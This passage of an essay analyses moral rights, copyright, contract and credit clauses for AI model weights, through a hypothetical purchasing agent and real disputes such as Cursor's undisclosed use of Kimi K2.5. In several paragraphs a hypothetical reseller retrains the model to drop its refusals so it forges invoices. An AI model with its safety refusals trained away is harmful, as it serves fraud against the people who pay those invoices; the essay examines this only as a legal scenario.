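It mostly supports a claim about names, though. Bambauer and Woods describe "Heart On My Sleeve", a song whose pseudonymous maker used AI voice filters to imitate Drake and The Weeknd. The record company UMG complained about lost compensation, but Bambauer and Woods also see an ethical objection to linking the artists with a song they neither created nor shaped. Nobody had altered any of their recordings. The harm came from the association, and Larkfield would have the same complaint if a stranger built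 a bad purchasing agent from scratch and called it Porter.

The name of an altered model can sometimes signal that someone other than the original developer shaped its behavior. Kang and colleagues describe GPT-4Chan, which a YouTuber made by fine-tuning an open-source language model on posts from the online forum 4chan and then put on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The name gave people an obvious explanation for output they found offensive, so the original model's developers had less to fear than if the YouTuber had kept their name.

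The public has a better reason to care about a model's source than about a painting's, because a hospital has to know whether Larkfield's warnings apply to the product it uses and what later developers changed. The makers in Kang and colleagues' study were unsure how to divide responsibility with the developers of the models they had started from, and they also used attribution tools to build their own reputations. A maker who wants publicity may give a prominent credit and say little about the training that made the model less safe, so serving the public requires a fuller record than serving the maker does. It does not require the model to stay the same, because an altered model with an accurate history may serve the public better than the original.

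### Autonomy strengthens one ground and weakens another

Larkfield has more reason to worry about its name than most authors do, because Porter Clinical keeps acting. A mutilated painting can harm its painter's reputation only among people who see it. If forty hospitals each let Porter Clinical send fifty emails a day, up to 2,000 messages a day could go out with Larkfield's name at the bottom, some of them to suppliers who never chose the product and have not read its documentation. Judge Lumbard doubted that a short disclaimer could correct the impression left by a broadcast, and a supplier who receives one rude email is in a similar position to a viewer.

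Yet the more Porter decides for itself, the less sense it makes to call its conduct Larkfield's work. In 2023 an American court refused to allow copyright registration for a work made without human creative involvement. Blaszczyk (2023), in *Contradictions of Computer-Generated Works' Protection*, explains that such decisions rest on whether the computer was used as a tool. A person who uses it that way can be the author of the result, but can no longer claim to have created it if the computer goes far enough beyond that role. The 2023 case suggests that Larkfield is not the author of an email that Porter composed to a supplier Larkfield had never heard of. It does not show that Porter's weights have no author, because it concerned a computer's output and not the program that produced it.

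These two effects can coexist because people blame companies for things that no one there intended, such as a carmaker's brakes failing. But the two effects make it awkward for Larkfield to claim Porter's caution as its own creation while disowning Porter's mistakes as the unforeseeable conduct of an autonomous system. A more consistent claim would cover only the behaviour that Larkfield deliberately trained, tested and publicly described, such as the spending check.

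The British government tried to draw a similar line for works that several people had changed. Its example, in Hansard's *HL Deb 10 December 1987 vol 491 cc375-427* (1987), was Mahler's unfinished tenth symphony, which the critic Deryck Cooke completed. If someone later spoiled only the passages Cooke had added, Beaverbrook argued, Mahler should have no right to object unless listeners were likely to take those passages for his. A scholar can separate Mahler's bars from Cooke's in the score, but nobody can divide Porter's weights that way, because fine-tuning may change all of them slightly. A court would have to ask which behaviour people attribute to Larkfield, which would depend largely on what Dunmore had told them.

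If a model could have an interest of its own in not being altered, that interest would not give developers a right over their models. It might give someone a reason to restrain developers, since Larkfield's retraining could violate the interest just as Dunmore's could. Larkfield would also have no authority to waive the interest for a fee.

### Three altered versions of Porter

A legislature could overlook all these difficulties, treat Larkfield as Porter's author and let it object to changes that harm its honour or reputation. Canadian courts have applied that test both leniently, accepting Snow's opinion because others in his field reasonably shared it, and strictly, requiring objective evidence of harm from Germain. The results for Porter would depend more on the name and the label than on which version a court chose.

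Dunmore first trains Porter to summarise patients' medical records, and sells it as Porter Clinical. Larkfield never tested the model for this work and wishes Dunmore had left it alone. Disappointment was not enough for Germain, and adapting a model to a new field is the sort of change legislators wanted to allow. Suppose the model then leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary. Larkfield's reputation may suffer if the hospital thinks Larkfield built the product for clinics, but a label could prevent this by stating that Dunmore trained the model on medical records and that Larkfield did not test the result. This version therefore raises only a question of attribution, even though a bad summary could kill someone.

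A reseller called Brack then retrains Porter to stop refusing requests and offers the result as "Porter by Larkfield". Clerks discover that it will forge invoices, and two newspapers report that Larkfield sells software for fraud. Larkfield would easily satisfy the lenient test, since other developers would share its dismay, and could probably satisfy the strict one by producing the news reports and some cancelled orders. Larkfield has both an attribution claim and an integrity claim.

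It is less obvious that Larkfield needs a remedy for both. In the same 1987 debate, the government proposed that an architect should be able to have their name removed from a building after an unjustified alteration, but not to stop the owner from altering it. People have to use buildings, and protecting the architect's reputation doesn't require them to keep the original layout. Applied to Brack, the rule would remove Larkfield's name from the download page and from the model's answers about who made it. After both changes, little of the damage to Larkfield's reputation would continue.

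British law already has a right close to this remedy, the right not to be falsely named as an author. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Key facts checklists* lists it among the rights of individuals who need not be authors, and the software exceptions in sections 79 and 81 apply to other rights. An engineer whose name Brack put on the stripped model might therefore be able to object. A company would more naturally rely on its trade mark.

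Finally, Brack renames the stripped model Quartermaster. Its page states that Brack made it from Porter and removed the refusals, and that Larkfield had no part in the change. A buyer who reads this has no reason to think worse of Larkfield. Larkfield might still want its name off the page, but the statement is true and useful to hospitals. Stephen King, similarly, could not prevent a true statement that a film was based on his story. The only attribution issue is whether Brack's account is accurate and stays with the model when other people copy it.

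Larkfield could reply that honour is more than reputation. Shoppers at the Eaton Centre may well have guessed that the management had added the ribbons, and Snow still won. But his geese were unique, whereas anyone who prefers the original Porter can still download it. A court would have to protect Larkfield's feelings about a copy that Larkfield had invited Brack to change. Those feelings are a weak basis for a right against strangers, especially since Larkfield is a company.

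Quartermaster will still forge invoices even if its label is accurate. If anyone should be able to stop Brack from distributing it, that has to be because it endangers the people who pay those invoices, who have more at stake than Larkfield does.

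## Whether a licence on model weights can be enforced

Larkfield would not need a moral right against Brack if Brack had broken the licence under which Larkfield released Porter. Suppose this licence requires anyone who passes on a copy to credit Larkfield and list their changes. The licence also forbids training away Porter's refusal to forge invoices, using Porter for fraud, and building a competing purchasing agent from its outputs. When Brack published Quartermaster, it credited Larkfield and described its changes, but it broke the licence by training away the refusal.

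Larkfield's options here depend on whether the licence rests on copyright or contract. Copyright binds everyone who copies a work, whereas a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably have no copyright in their weights, and that contract law provides only some of the protection copyright would.

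### Copyright in the weights

American copyright protects only what a person has created. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said that a human must have had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. It compared someone who prompts an image model to a customer who commissions a painting, because the customer chooses the subject but the artist decides how to paint it. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison suits training at least as well, because the training program, not Larkfield's engineers, set Porter's weights. The engineer who wrote the sample negotiations may own the copyright in them, but probably not in the weights trained on them.

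Their other objection is that weights are functional. The US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, however it is written down. Porter's weights determine which calculations a computer does to turn a hospital's request into an order, so they look more like a procedure than a description of one. This objection would apply even if an engineer had chosen every weight by hand.

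A developer's best answer is that ordinary software is functional too. In 1983 an American appeals court held that copying object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, can infringe copyright even though people cannot read it. Someone who downloads Porter also copies the whole file, whereas the defendants in most cases about functional elements had copied only part of a program, such as its interface. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, and that weights have no such original. This is persuasive, but it is an argument about authorship, and it does not explain why the functional objection should defeat a claim to a whole set of weights when it does not defeat a claim to a whole program.

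The emphasis is different in Europe, where a legal blog post, Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, treats function as a harder problem than authorship. It allows that high-level control over training might be enough for authorship, although developers often can't predict or interpret the result. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that expression is not original where its technical function dictates it, and a weight can be expressed only as its own numerical value. That argument is open to challenge because training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights that behave much alike, and function does not dictate either set. However, the differences between them come from chance rather than a person's choices, so authorship is still a problem for the developer.

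Larkfield probably owns the copyright in the software it supplied for running Porter, but Brack can run the weights with other software. Larkfield could also claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. American law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged the contents creatively, and taking whatever is available on the internet does not meet that test. Larkfield would also have to argue that a model stores its training data, as authors do when they sue AI companies.

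Licence writers have started to plan for the possibility that nobody owns the weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, quoted in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026), says of a weights file that "it's basically data at that point". In May 2026 the foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence that grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so that recipients don't have to work out which of them exist. This is a sensible way to give permission, but it would not help Larkfield forbid anything, because Larkfield would have to prove that it held a right before it could enforce it.

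### The European database right

The European Union gives database makers a separate right that does not require an author. Under a 1996 directive, someone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The Wolters Kluwer post argues that this right could cover weights.

A developer would first have to show that a weights file is a database, meaning a collection of independent items that are methodically arranged and can be retrieved individually. A program can look up a single weight, but the number means nothing to a person. In an early decision, the Court of Justice required items to keep their value when separated from the rest. It later accepted a topographical map as a database and told courts to consider the value of the extracted material to anyone interested in it. According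 to the post, this leaves enough room for weights to qualify. But it is hard to imagine who would want a single weight, since people usually want the whole file or large blocks of it.

The investment requirement is harder to meet. In British Horseracing Board v William Hill, the court counted money spent on finding and collecting existing items, but not money spent on creating them. Training seems to create weights, so money spent on training may not count. The post suggests that weights represent information already in the training data, or that numbers exist anyway and training merely collects and organises them. The second suggestion would make every digital photograph a collection of existing numbers. The first is better, since Porter's weights do reflect patterns in its data, but Larkfield still created a new representation of that information.

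If the argument succeeded, the right would last fifteen years, and a substantial new investment, perhaps in retraining, could start a new term. Larkfield could use the right against a downstream developer whose product still contained a substantial part of the original. Courts would have to decide whether Porter Clinical does, since Dunmore's fine-tuning, merging and rounding may have changed nearly every weight. The right belongs only to people and companies based in the EU, so a developer in Lyon might be able to enforce a licence that a developer in Seattle could not.

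### Conditions and covenants

Even if Larkfield held a copyright in Porter, it would have to show that breaking the licence infringes that copyright. The leading American case on this point is about software for model trains.

Jacobsen owned the copyright in the software and let anyone use it free of charge under the Artistic License, an open-source licence. Katzer copied and modified some of the files without including the licence information or the description of changes that the licence required (Berquist, 2008, *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses May Constitute Copyright Infringement*). Katzer used the code in a commercial product. Jacobsen sued for infringement and, like Snow, asked for an injunction before trial.

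The trial court called the licence "intentionally broad" and decided that Katzer had at most broken a contract. It refused the injunction because a breach of contract does not by itself lead a court to presume irreparable harm. On 13 August 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit overturned that decision. According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*, the appeals court held that the terms were conditions and sent the case back to the trial court.

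A condition limits the permission a licence gives. If Jacobsen allows copying only on condition that people describe their changes, someone who copies without describing them has no permission and infringes his copyright. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission, so someone who breaks it still has permission to copy and is liable only for breach of contract. Proskauer's *Federal Circuit Says Open Source License Conditions Are Enforceable as Copyright Condition* (2008) identifies this distinction as the central issue in the case.

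The distinction matters a great deal for software that people give away, because contract damages normally compensate for a financial loss, and Jacobsen had charged nothing. For copyright infringement, according to Google's open-source site, a court can award up to $150,000 per work without proof of loss, or the owner's actual losses and the infringer's profits. It can also impound copies, award legal fees and order the infringer to stop.

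Henderson and Lemley note that an owner can sue for infringement only over limits closely tied to the rights copyright grants, such as copying, adapting and distributing. A developer therefore can't turn every term into a condition by calling it one. Larkfield's rules about credit and listing changes closely resemble Jacobsen's and apply when someone distributes a copy. Its rule against training away the refusal limits adaptation, so it could probably be a condition too. The rule against fraud is more likely to be a covenant, because a person can defraud a hospital without copying anything. If copyright covered the weights, Larkfield's attribution and integrity claims would be easier to enforce than its restrictions on use.

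All of this depends on the copyright. Jacobsen could withdraw permission that Katzer needed. But if nobody owns the copyright in Porter's weights, Brack never needed permission to copy or change them, so it loses nothing when Larkfield withdraws that permission, however well the licence is drafted.

### Who agreed to the licence

Without copyright, Larkfield has to rely on a contract, so it must show that Brack agreed to one. American courts usually enforce terms that a person accepts by clicking a button. They are unlikely to enforce terms that are only linked on a website. A notice next to a sign-in button, saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms, falls in between. Meta and Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion, now require people to click to accept their terms before downloading models from their official pages. If Larkfield does the same and Brack downloads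 Porter from Larkfield's official page, they probably have a contract.

But Brack might have found Porter on another site, where a stranger had uploaded it without the licence. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. They write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't". Brack made no promise to Larkfield, and Larkfield can't enforce the stranger's promise against Brack.

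Larkfield could require everyone who shares Porter to pass on the same terms. If Dunmore left them out, Larkfield could sue Dunmore, but that would not stop Brack from distributing Quartermaster. Larkfield would also have to prove its losses from the omission, which is difficult when it gives the model away. American courts have sometimes enforced terms that bind later holders of a particular object or copy of a program. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for AI models, because there is probably no property for the terms to attach to. Laws that rely on developers to pass duties down by contract, such as California's AI Transparency Act, have the same weakness.

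### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a clear agreement between Larkfield and Brack might fail in an American court. Contract law is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts treat a contract claim as equivalent unless it requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying.

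Larkfield probably can't escape preemption just because its weights have no copyright. One federal appeals court has described the Copyright Act's preemption as "notably broader than the wing of its protection". Congress deliberately left some things free for everyone to use, and letting a company reclaim them through a standard-form licence could undo that choice.

Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced a licence that a seller had packaged with its database to prohibit commercial use. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed him. On that view, the agreement is nearly always the extra element, and Larkfield could hold Brack to its promise.

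The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a different approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions through an intermediary and drawing visitors away from Genius by displaying them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of use. The court found that Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright law governs, and held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim.

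Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold the data. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the California judge William Alsup held that copyright law overrode X's claims over this scraping and selling. He asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the aims of copyright law, even if the contract claim was not strictly equivalent to copyright. X had only a non-exclusive licence from its users, but it wanted to exclude others from their posts. Its terms would also have removed the defence of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying, and restricted the use of material that nobody can own, such as user names and likes. Alsup distinguished X's mass terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. Larkfield might therefore do better with a separately negotiated agreement with Dunmore than with a standard licence on its download page.

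A developer could try to avoid preemption by arguing that weights are so purely functional that they lie outside copyright's subject matter, so the licence does not conflict with the Copyright Act. No court seems to have tested this argument for weights. In 2004 another federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about ideas, but Henderson and Lemley consider that decision plainly wrong and hope other courts will ignore it.

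### Bans on competition and rules against harm

Larkfield's ban on building a competitor from Porter's outputs is the term a court is least likely to enforce. It would control what people do with copied text that Larkfield does not own, which is close to what Genius attempted. It would also deny competitors a fair use argument that AI companies rely on when they train on other people's work. If Larkfield did own a copyright and sued for infringement, a court might refuse to enforce the copyright because Larkfield was misusing it. An American court refused on that ground in 1990, in a case about a software licence that barred the customer from competing for ninety-nine years.

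The rule against fraud has a better chance because it concerns the purpose of the use. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that copies social media posts into ChatGPT and posts the replies as part of a disinformation campaign. The group copies text at every step, but OpenAI's complaint would be about deception and the resulting damage to its business. A court could treat that as the extra element. Alsup also accepted that copyright law need not override state privacy laws, which have a different purpose, and the same reasoning could protect a rule against fraud. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific terms to do better than vague ones, although they warn that Alsup's approach could defeat even responsible-use terms.

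Terms about credit and alteration are harder to classify. Henderson and Lemley group naming rules for derivative models and limits on modification with the terms that directly concern copying and adaptation, which makes them easy to challenge as preempted. Because Larkfield's attribution and integrity terms resemble copyright's own rights, they would work well as conditions if Larkfield had a copyright but are more vulnerable as contract terms if it does not.

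Larkfield could argue that the rule about forged invoices protects the people who would pay them, which would bring it closer to the rule against fraud. That argument is much weaker for a rule requiring Dunmore to put "Porter" in its product's name.

Other American laws are unlikely to help. In 2024 the Copyright Office said that bypassing a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, does not violate the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that people with lawful access to a computer do not violate the main anti-hacking statute merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Brack has all of Porter on its own machines, so it does not need access to anyone else's. Trade secret law is also unlikely to help, because Larkfield has published the weights.

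### Takedown notices and missing lawsuits

A developer may be able to get copies of its weights removed without proving its rights in court. In 2023, after the weights for its LLaMA model leaked online, Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies. American law lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing material, and a site that complies can avoid liability. No judge reviews the request first, so Meta could send the notices without first proving that it held a copyright in the weights.

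According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. When a recipient contests a notice, the claimant generally has to sue to keep the material offline, so Meta would have had to defend a copyright that may not exist. People hosting the copies had to either remove files they might have been entitled to share or risk a dispute with one of the world's largest companies.

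Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model developer had gone to court to seek money or an injunction over such terms. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, prohibited uses that would have included making sexual images of people without their consent, but its developer had not sued the people who made them. No such lawsuit appears to have made the news since, but a developer could have sued or settled without much publicity.

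Litigation costs are an unlikely explanation, because many developers can afford lawyers. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies make awkward plaintiffs because many of them trained their models on websites whose owners had forbidden it. If such a company persuades a court to enforce terms of use strictly, it helps those owners sue it, and if it loses, users learn that they can ignore its terms.

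Public authorities can sue over the misuse of a model without relying on its licence. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The city relied on California's unfair competition law, so its case did not depend on whether the developers' licences were valid or whether the developers wanted to enforce them.

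A licence that would fail in court can still affect people who take it seriously. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that the restrictions in custom model licences are often elaborate and hard to interpret, which creates legal risk for companies using the models. A hospital's lawyers might spend days deciding whether a purchasing assistant complies with Porter's licence, or reject the product to be safe. Brack can ignore the licence, so much of the burden falls on the people least likely to misuse the model.

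### Two judgments from Beijing

A developer in China has won a case over copied weights. In June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced an effect that turns a user's face into a manga character. The company had trained the effect's model on artist-drawn characters and matching data from real people. Seven weeks later, Yiruike added a similar effect to its app, B612. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court found the two models highly similar in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, the parts that detect patterns in an image.

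Yiruike said it had commissioned its model from another developer but could not produce evidence of independent training. The two effects also had similar flaws. The trial court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan for its losses and 100,000 yuan for costs, according to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from a Beijing government and party office (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室). Douyin had asked for more than 5 million yuan. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the award on 31 March 2025.

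The courts relied on a general rule against unfair competition rather than copyright. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), Douyin had invested heavily in a model that gave it a commercial advantage. Yiruike avoided the expense of training and then competed for the same users. The courts therefore did not have to decide who wrote the weights, but their reasoning does not settle Larkfield's case. Yiruike took a model that Douyin had never offered to the public, whereas Larkfield invited people to copy and change Porter.

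Another judgment in the Beijing casebook comes closer, although it concerned training data. A company had recorded 1,505 hours of spoken Mandarin and published 200 of them under an open licence. A Shanghai technology company offered those 200 hours on its own website, where visitors had to register to download them. The Beijing Internet Court found no copyright, because the selection and arrangement were not original, and no trade secret, because the owner had published the recordings. It still found unfair competition, reasoning that whether users follow an open licence is an important factor in judging whether they respected the ethics of the data business. It awarded 100,000 yuan plus 2,300 yuan in costs, and the appeal court agreed.

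The judgments suggest that a Chinese court might hold a rival company to Porter's licence even if nobody owns the weights. They help Larkfield less against a hobbyist who removes the refusals and sells nothing, because the law protects fair competition between businesses. The casebook's commentary on the Douyin case also warns courts not to apply the general rule too broadly. It adds that models may lawfully resemble one another when developers draw on public research or make legitimate improvements.

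The company that recorded the speech also asked for a public apology, a remedy that might suit an author whose work someone had mistreated. The Beijing Internet Court refused to order one because the company had suffered a financial loss and the case did not involve personal rights.

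## Licence terms that require credit

The credit rule in Larkfield's licence restricts Dunmore less than the rest of the licence does. Dunmore may change Porter and sell the result as long as it says where the model came from. A company that breaks such a rule can be embarrassed even if no court would ever punish it, as the coding company Cursor was in March 2026.

### Files, screens and names

Under most licences that require credit, people must keep a notice with the files. The MIT licence, a short open-source licence that many model developers use, allows almost anything as long as every copy includes the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they change and to pass on the credits in any file named NOTICE. These rules apply only to people who distribute copies. If Dunmore keeps Porter Clinical on its own servers and sells hospitals access,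 it distributes no copies, so it could omit credit to Larkfield without breaking either licence.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, wanted credit from online services as well. It released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 under the MIT licence with one extra clause, quoted in full in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (Willison, 2026). Any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

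Moonshot first used the clause in July 2025, for Kimi K2. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Maffulli (2025) asked an open-source mailing list for opinions on the wording, since some people considered it incompatible with the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for calling a licence open source. "Badgeware" is software that users must label with its maker's brand. Some developers restrict large companies further. According to Willison, the French developer Mistral released its coding model Devstral 2 under a licence that gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

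Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a licence that requires anyone who distributes the model, or offers a product containing it, to display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. Anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to make or improve another model, and then distributes that model, must also begin its name with "Llama".

Developers have not always obeyed this rule, which earlier Llama licences also contained. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned a version of Llama and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with its own name first. Others credit the source model in this way even when its licence, like the Apache 2.0 licence on Alibaba's Qwen, does not require it. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a Chinese article on the spread of the country's open models, notes that Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen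 and named it Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.

### Cursor and the missing name

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI models. On 19 March 2026 it released Composer 2, an autonomous model for software work, and called it "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5.

According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours. Fynn ran a proxy, a program that relays and records an application's internet traffic, and read the requests Cursor was sending. The requests contained the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". "Kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5 with a "p" for the point, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, which Cursor had said it used. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote, in a post that drew 2.6 million views. Cursor's previous model had blocked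 this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) reports that Moonshot at first raised concerns about a possible licence violation and that its engineers publicly analysed the evidence. Cursor's interface called the model Composer 2 and did not mention Kimi.

Cursor seems to have been far above the threshold for displaying the name. The newsletter Natural 20 put its reported annualised revenue at $2 billion. Companies usually calculate that figure by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so Cursor was earning about $167 million a month, more than eight times the $20 million in the clause. Even if the report had overstated revenue fivefold, Cursor would still have been above the threshold. Composer 2 brought in only part of the revenue, because Cursor's customers can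 also choose other companies' models, but the clause counts all the revenue of the product that uses the model, which in this case is the editor.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection on 20 March. In posts that Dataconomy reproduces, he said that only about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model went into the base, and that Cursor had done the rest. He added that Cursor was following the licence through its inference partner's terms. That partner was Fireworks AI, which runs models on its own machines for other companies.

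Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a statement on 20 March, which Willison (2026) quotes in full. The company said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and described Cursor's access through Fireworks as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, admitted it had been "a miss" to leave Kimi out of the announcement.

Moonshot's statement settled whether it still had a complaint, but did not explain why the display clause no longer applied. The K2.5 clause had no exception for a partner's customers. The most likely explanation is that Fireworks had a separate agreement with Moonshot that let its customers use the model on other terms, since a licensor can offer a second licence. If so, Cursor may not have broken any licence. Such an agreement could waive Moonshot's claim to credit, but Cursor's users were still as uninformed about which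 model was editing their code as they would have been after a breach.

VentureBeat suggests that Cursor stayed silent because investors had valued it at $29.3 billion partly as a research lab, and because a Chinese base model was sensitive to disclose to American customers. These are guesses, but they would explain why a company might avoid giving a credit that is easy to include.

Moonshot got credit through publicity after its licence had failed to secure it. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, names Kimi K2.5 and explains why the company chose it. The company had compared possible base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a program's state and how efficiently they ran. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, published on Cursor's website, Rush thanked the Kimi team. Cursor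 later used the same base for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### A credit that a partner's customers can skip

Moonshot rewrote its terms when it published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page keeps the display rule and its thresholds, but requires the new model's name. It exempts internal use and anyone who uses the model through Moonshot's official products or its "certified inference partners". A company in Cursor's position could now leave the name out by buying access from Moonshot or a certified partner.

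The new licence is stricter with companies that host the model. A business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it lets customers run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over it and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months. That is about $1.7 million a month, a twelfth of the revenue that triggers the display rule. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the figure "comically low" and says the rule will probably cover nearly every cloud platform that resells models. An editor like Cursor is probably exempt, because the licence excludes products that only embed the model in particular features.

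Moonshot waives its display rule for customers who get the model through one of its partners. That suggests the rule is at least partly a bargaining tool to steer large users towards those partners. This isn't improper, but it makes the rule hard to defend as a way of informing the public, because people need to know about the base model whoever hosts it.

### Rakuten's licence file

Two days before Composer 2 appeared, the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it had developed with government support. Rakuten (2026) called it "Japan's largest high-performance AI model". The company said it had drawn on "the best from the open source community" and on its own data and research, but it did not name DeepSeek.

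Developers found that Rakuten AI 3.0's configuration file, which tells software how to load the weights, gave the model type as "deepseek_v3". The number of layers and the other dimensions also matched DeepSeek's V3 model. According to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), Rakuten had replaced DeepSeek's MIT licence file with its own Apache 2.0 licence. After people complained, it added a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

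The MIT licence let Rakuten alter the model, sell it and put its own additions under Apache 2.0. In return, Rakuten only had to include a short text file. Adding the NOTICE file brought it closer to compliance, but few people probably learned anything from it. Rakuten's Hugging Face page for the model repeats the line about the open-source community without naming DeepSeek, and its suggested citation lists Rakuten as the only author. A hospital choosing a model from that page would have to search the files to learn that it was based on DeepSeek's work.

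National prestige gives developers a reason to leave foreign names out. In September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN introduced its M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". According to Huxiu, readers noticed that it had exactly as many parameters as MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, and the man who had announced it then confirmed that HUMAIN had built on MiniMax's work. Huxiu also describes Upstage, a South Korean team in a government competition for home-grown models, whose project still contained copyright marks from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Huxiu treats these marks as traces that Upstage had failed to clean up, but users are supposed to keep such marks under an open-source licence. If critics use them as evidence of copying, other teams have a reason to delete them.

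### Notices missing at the source

Rakuten's missing file was unusual mainly because people noticed it. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for such files on a large scale. They traced 124,278 chains that run from a training dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. They collected 4,077 models from the chains in which the dataset, model and application were all labelled MIT, Apache or BSD (another licence that requires little more than a notice). They then used a scanner to look for a copyright line naming the rights holder and for the full licence text, counting a text match of 90 per cent or more.

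Only 171 of the models, or 4.2 per cent, included the licence text, and 132, or 3.2 per cent, had both the text and a copyright line. Among 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, seven, or 1.5 per cent, had both. By comparison, 74.2 per cent of the applications on GitHub had both.

Developers therefore cause much of the missing credit themselves. Jewitt and colleagues think site design may explain the gap. GitHub encourages people to add a licence file, whereas Hugging Face lets an uploader just write "MIT" in a model's description. Dunmore can't pass on a notice that Larkfield never wrote. Jewitt and colleagues also warn that reuse without the required text may fall outside the licence, although this matters less if nobody owns copyright in the weights.

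For the models that did have both items, they next checked whether the copyright line reached the applications that used them. It appeared in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75 per cent. The other 1,983 applications did not necessarily break a licence. The researchers identified users of a model by finding code that loads it, and such code can fetch the weights from Hugging Face each time it runs without redistributing them. The search also required the exact words of the notice, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed a credit in the developer's own words.

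### What OpenMDW-1.1 leaves out

OpenMDW-1.1, the Linux Foundation's licence for AI models, requires very little. Anyone who distributes any part of the model must include a copy of the agreement and keep the copyright notices and "other notices of origin" that came with it. They do not have to show a name to users or put it in the title of a derivative. The foundation explained in *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025), written for the first version, that people who share only a model's outputs need not include any notice.

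In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted OpenMDW-1.1 to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, and compared it with Apache 2.0. OpenMDW-1.1 drops Apache's separate rule about NOTICE files and its requirement to state changes, but it is harsher on people who sue. Under Apache 2.0, they lose their patent licence if they claim that the work infringes a patent. Under OpenMDW-1.1, they lose all their rights to the model if they claim that it infringes a patent or a copyright, unless the other side sued first.

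Dropping the NOTICE rule changes little, because Larkfield could write its credit as a notice of origin. The lack of a requirement to state changes matters more to a developer that fears blame. Under OpenMDW-1.1, Dunmore could retrain Porter and pass on Larkfield's notice untouched without disclosing the retraining. A hospital that read the notice would learn who made Porter but not that someone else had altered it.

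Apache's rule, however, requires only a prominent notice that a person changed a file, not a description of the change. With software, a programmer can find the change by comparing the old and new files line by line. But if the hospital were told only that Dunmore had changed a file of a trillion numbers, it would know that Larkfield had not tested this version, but not whether the spending check still worked.

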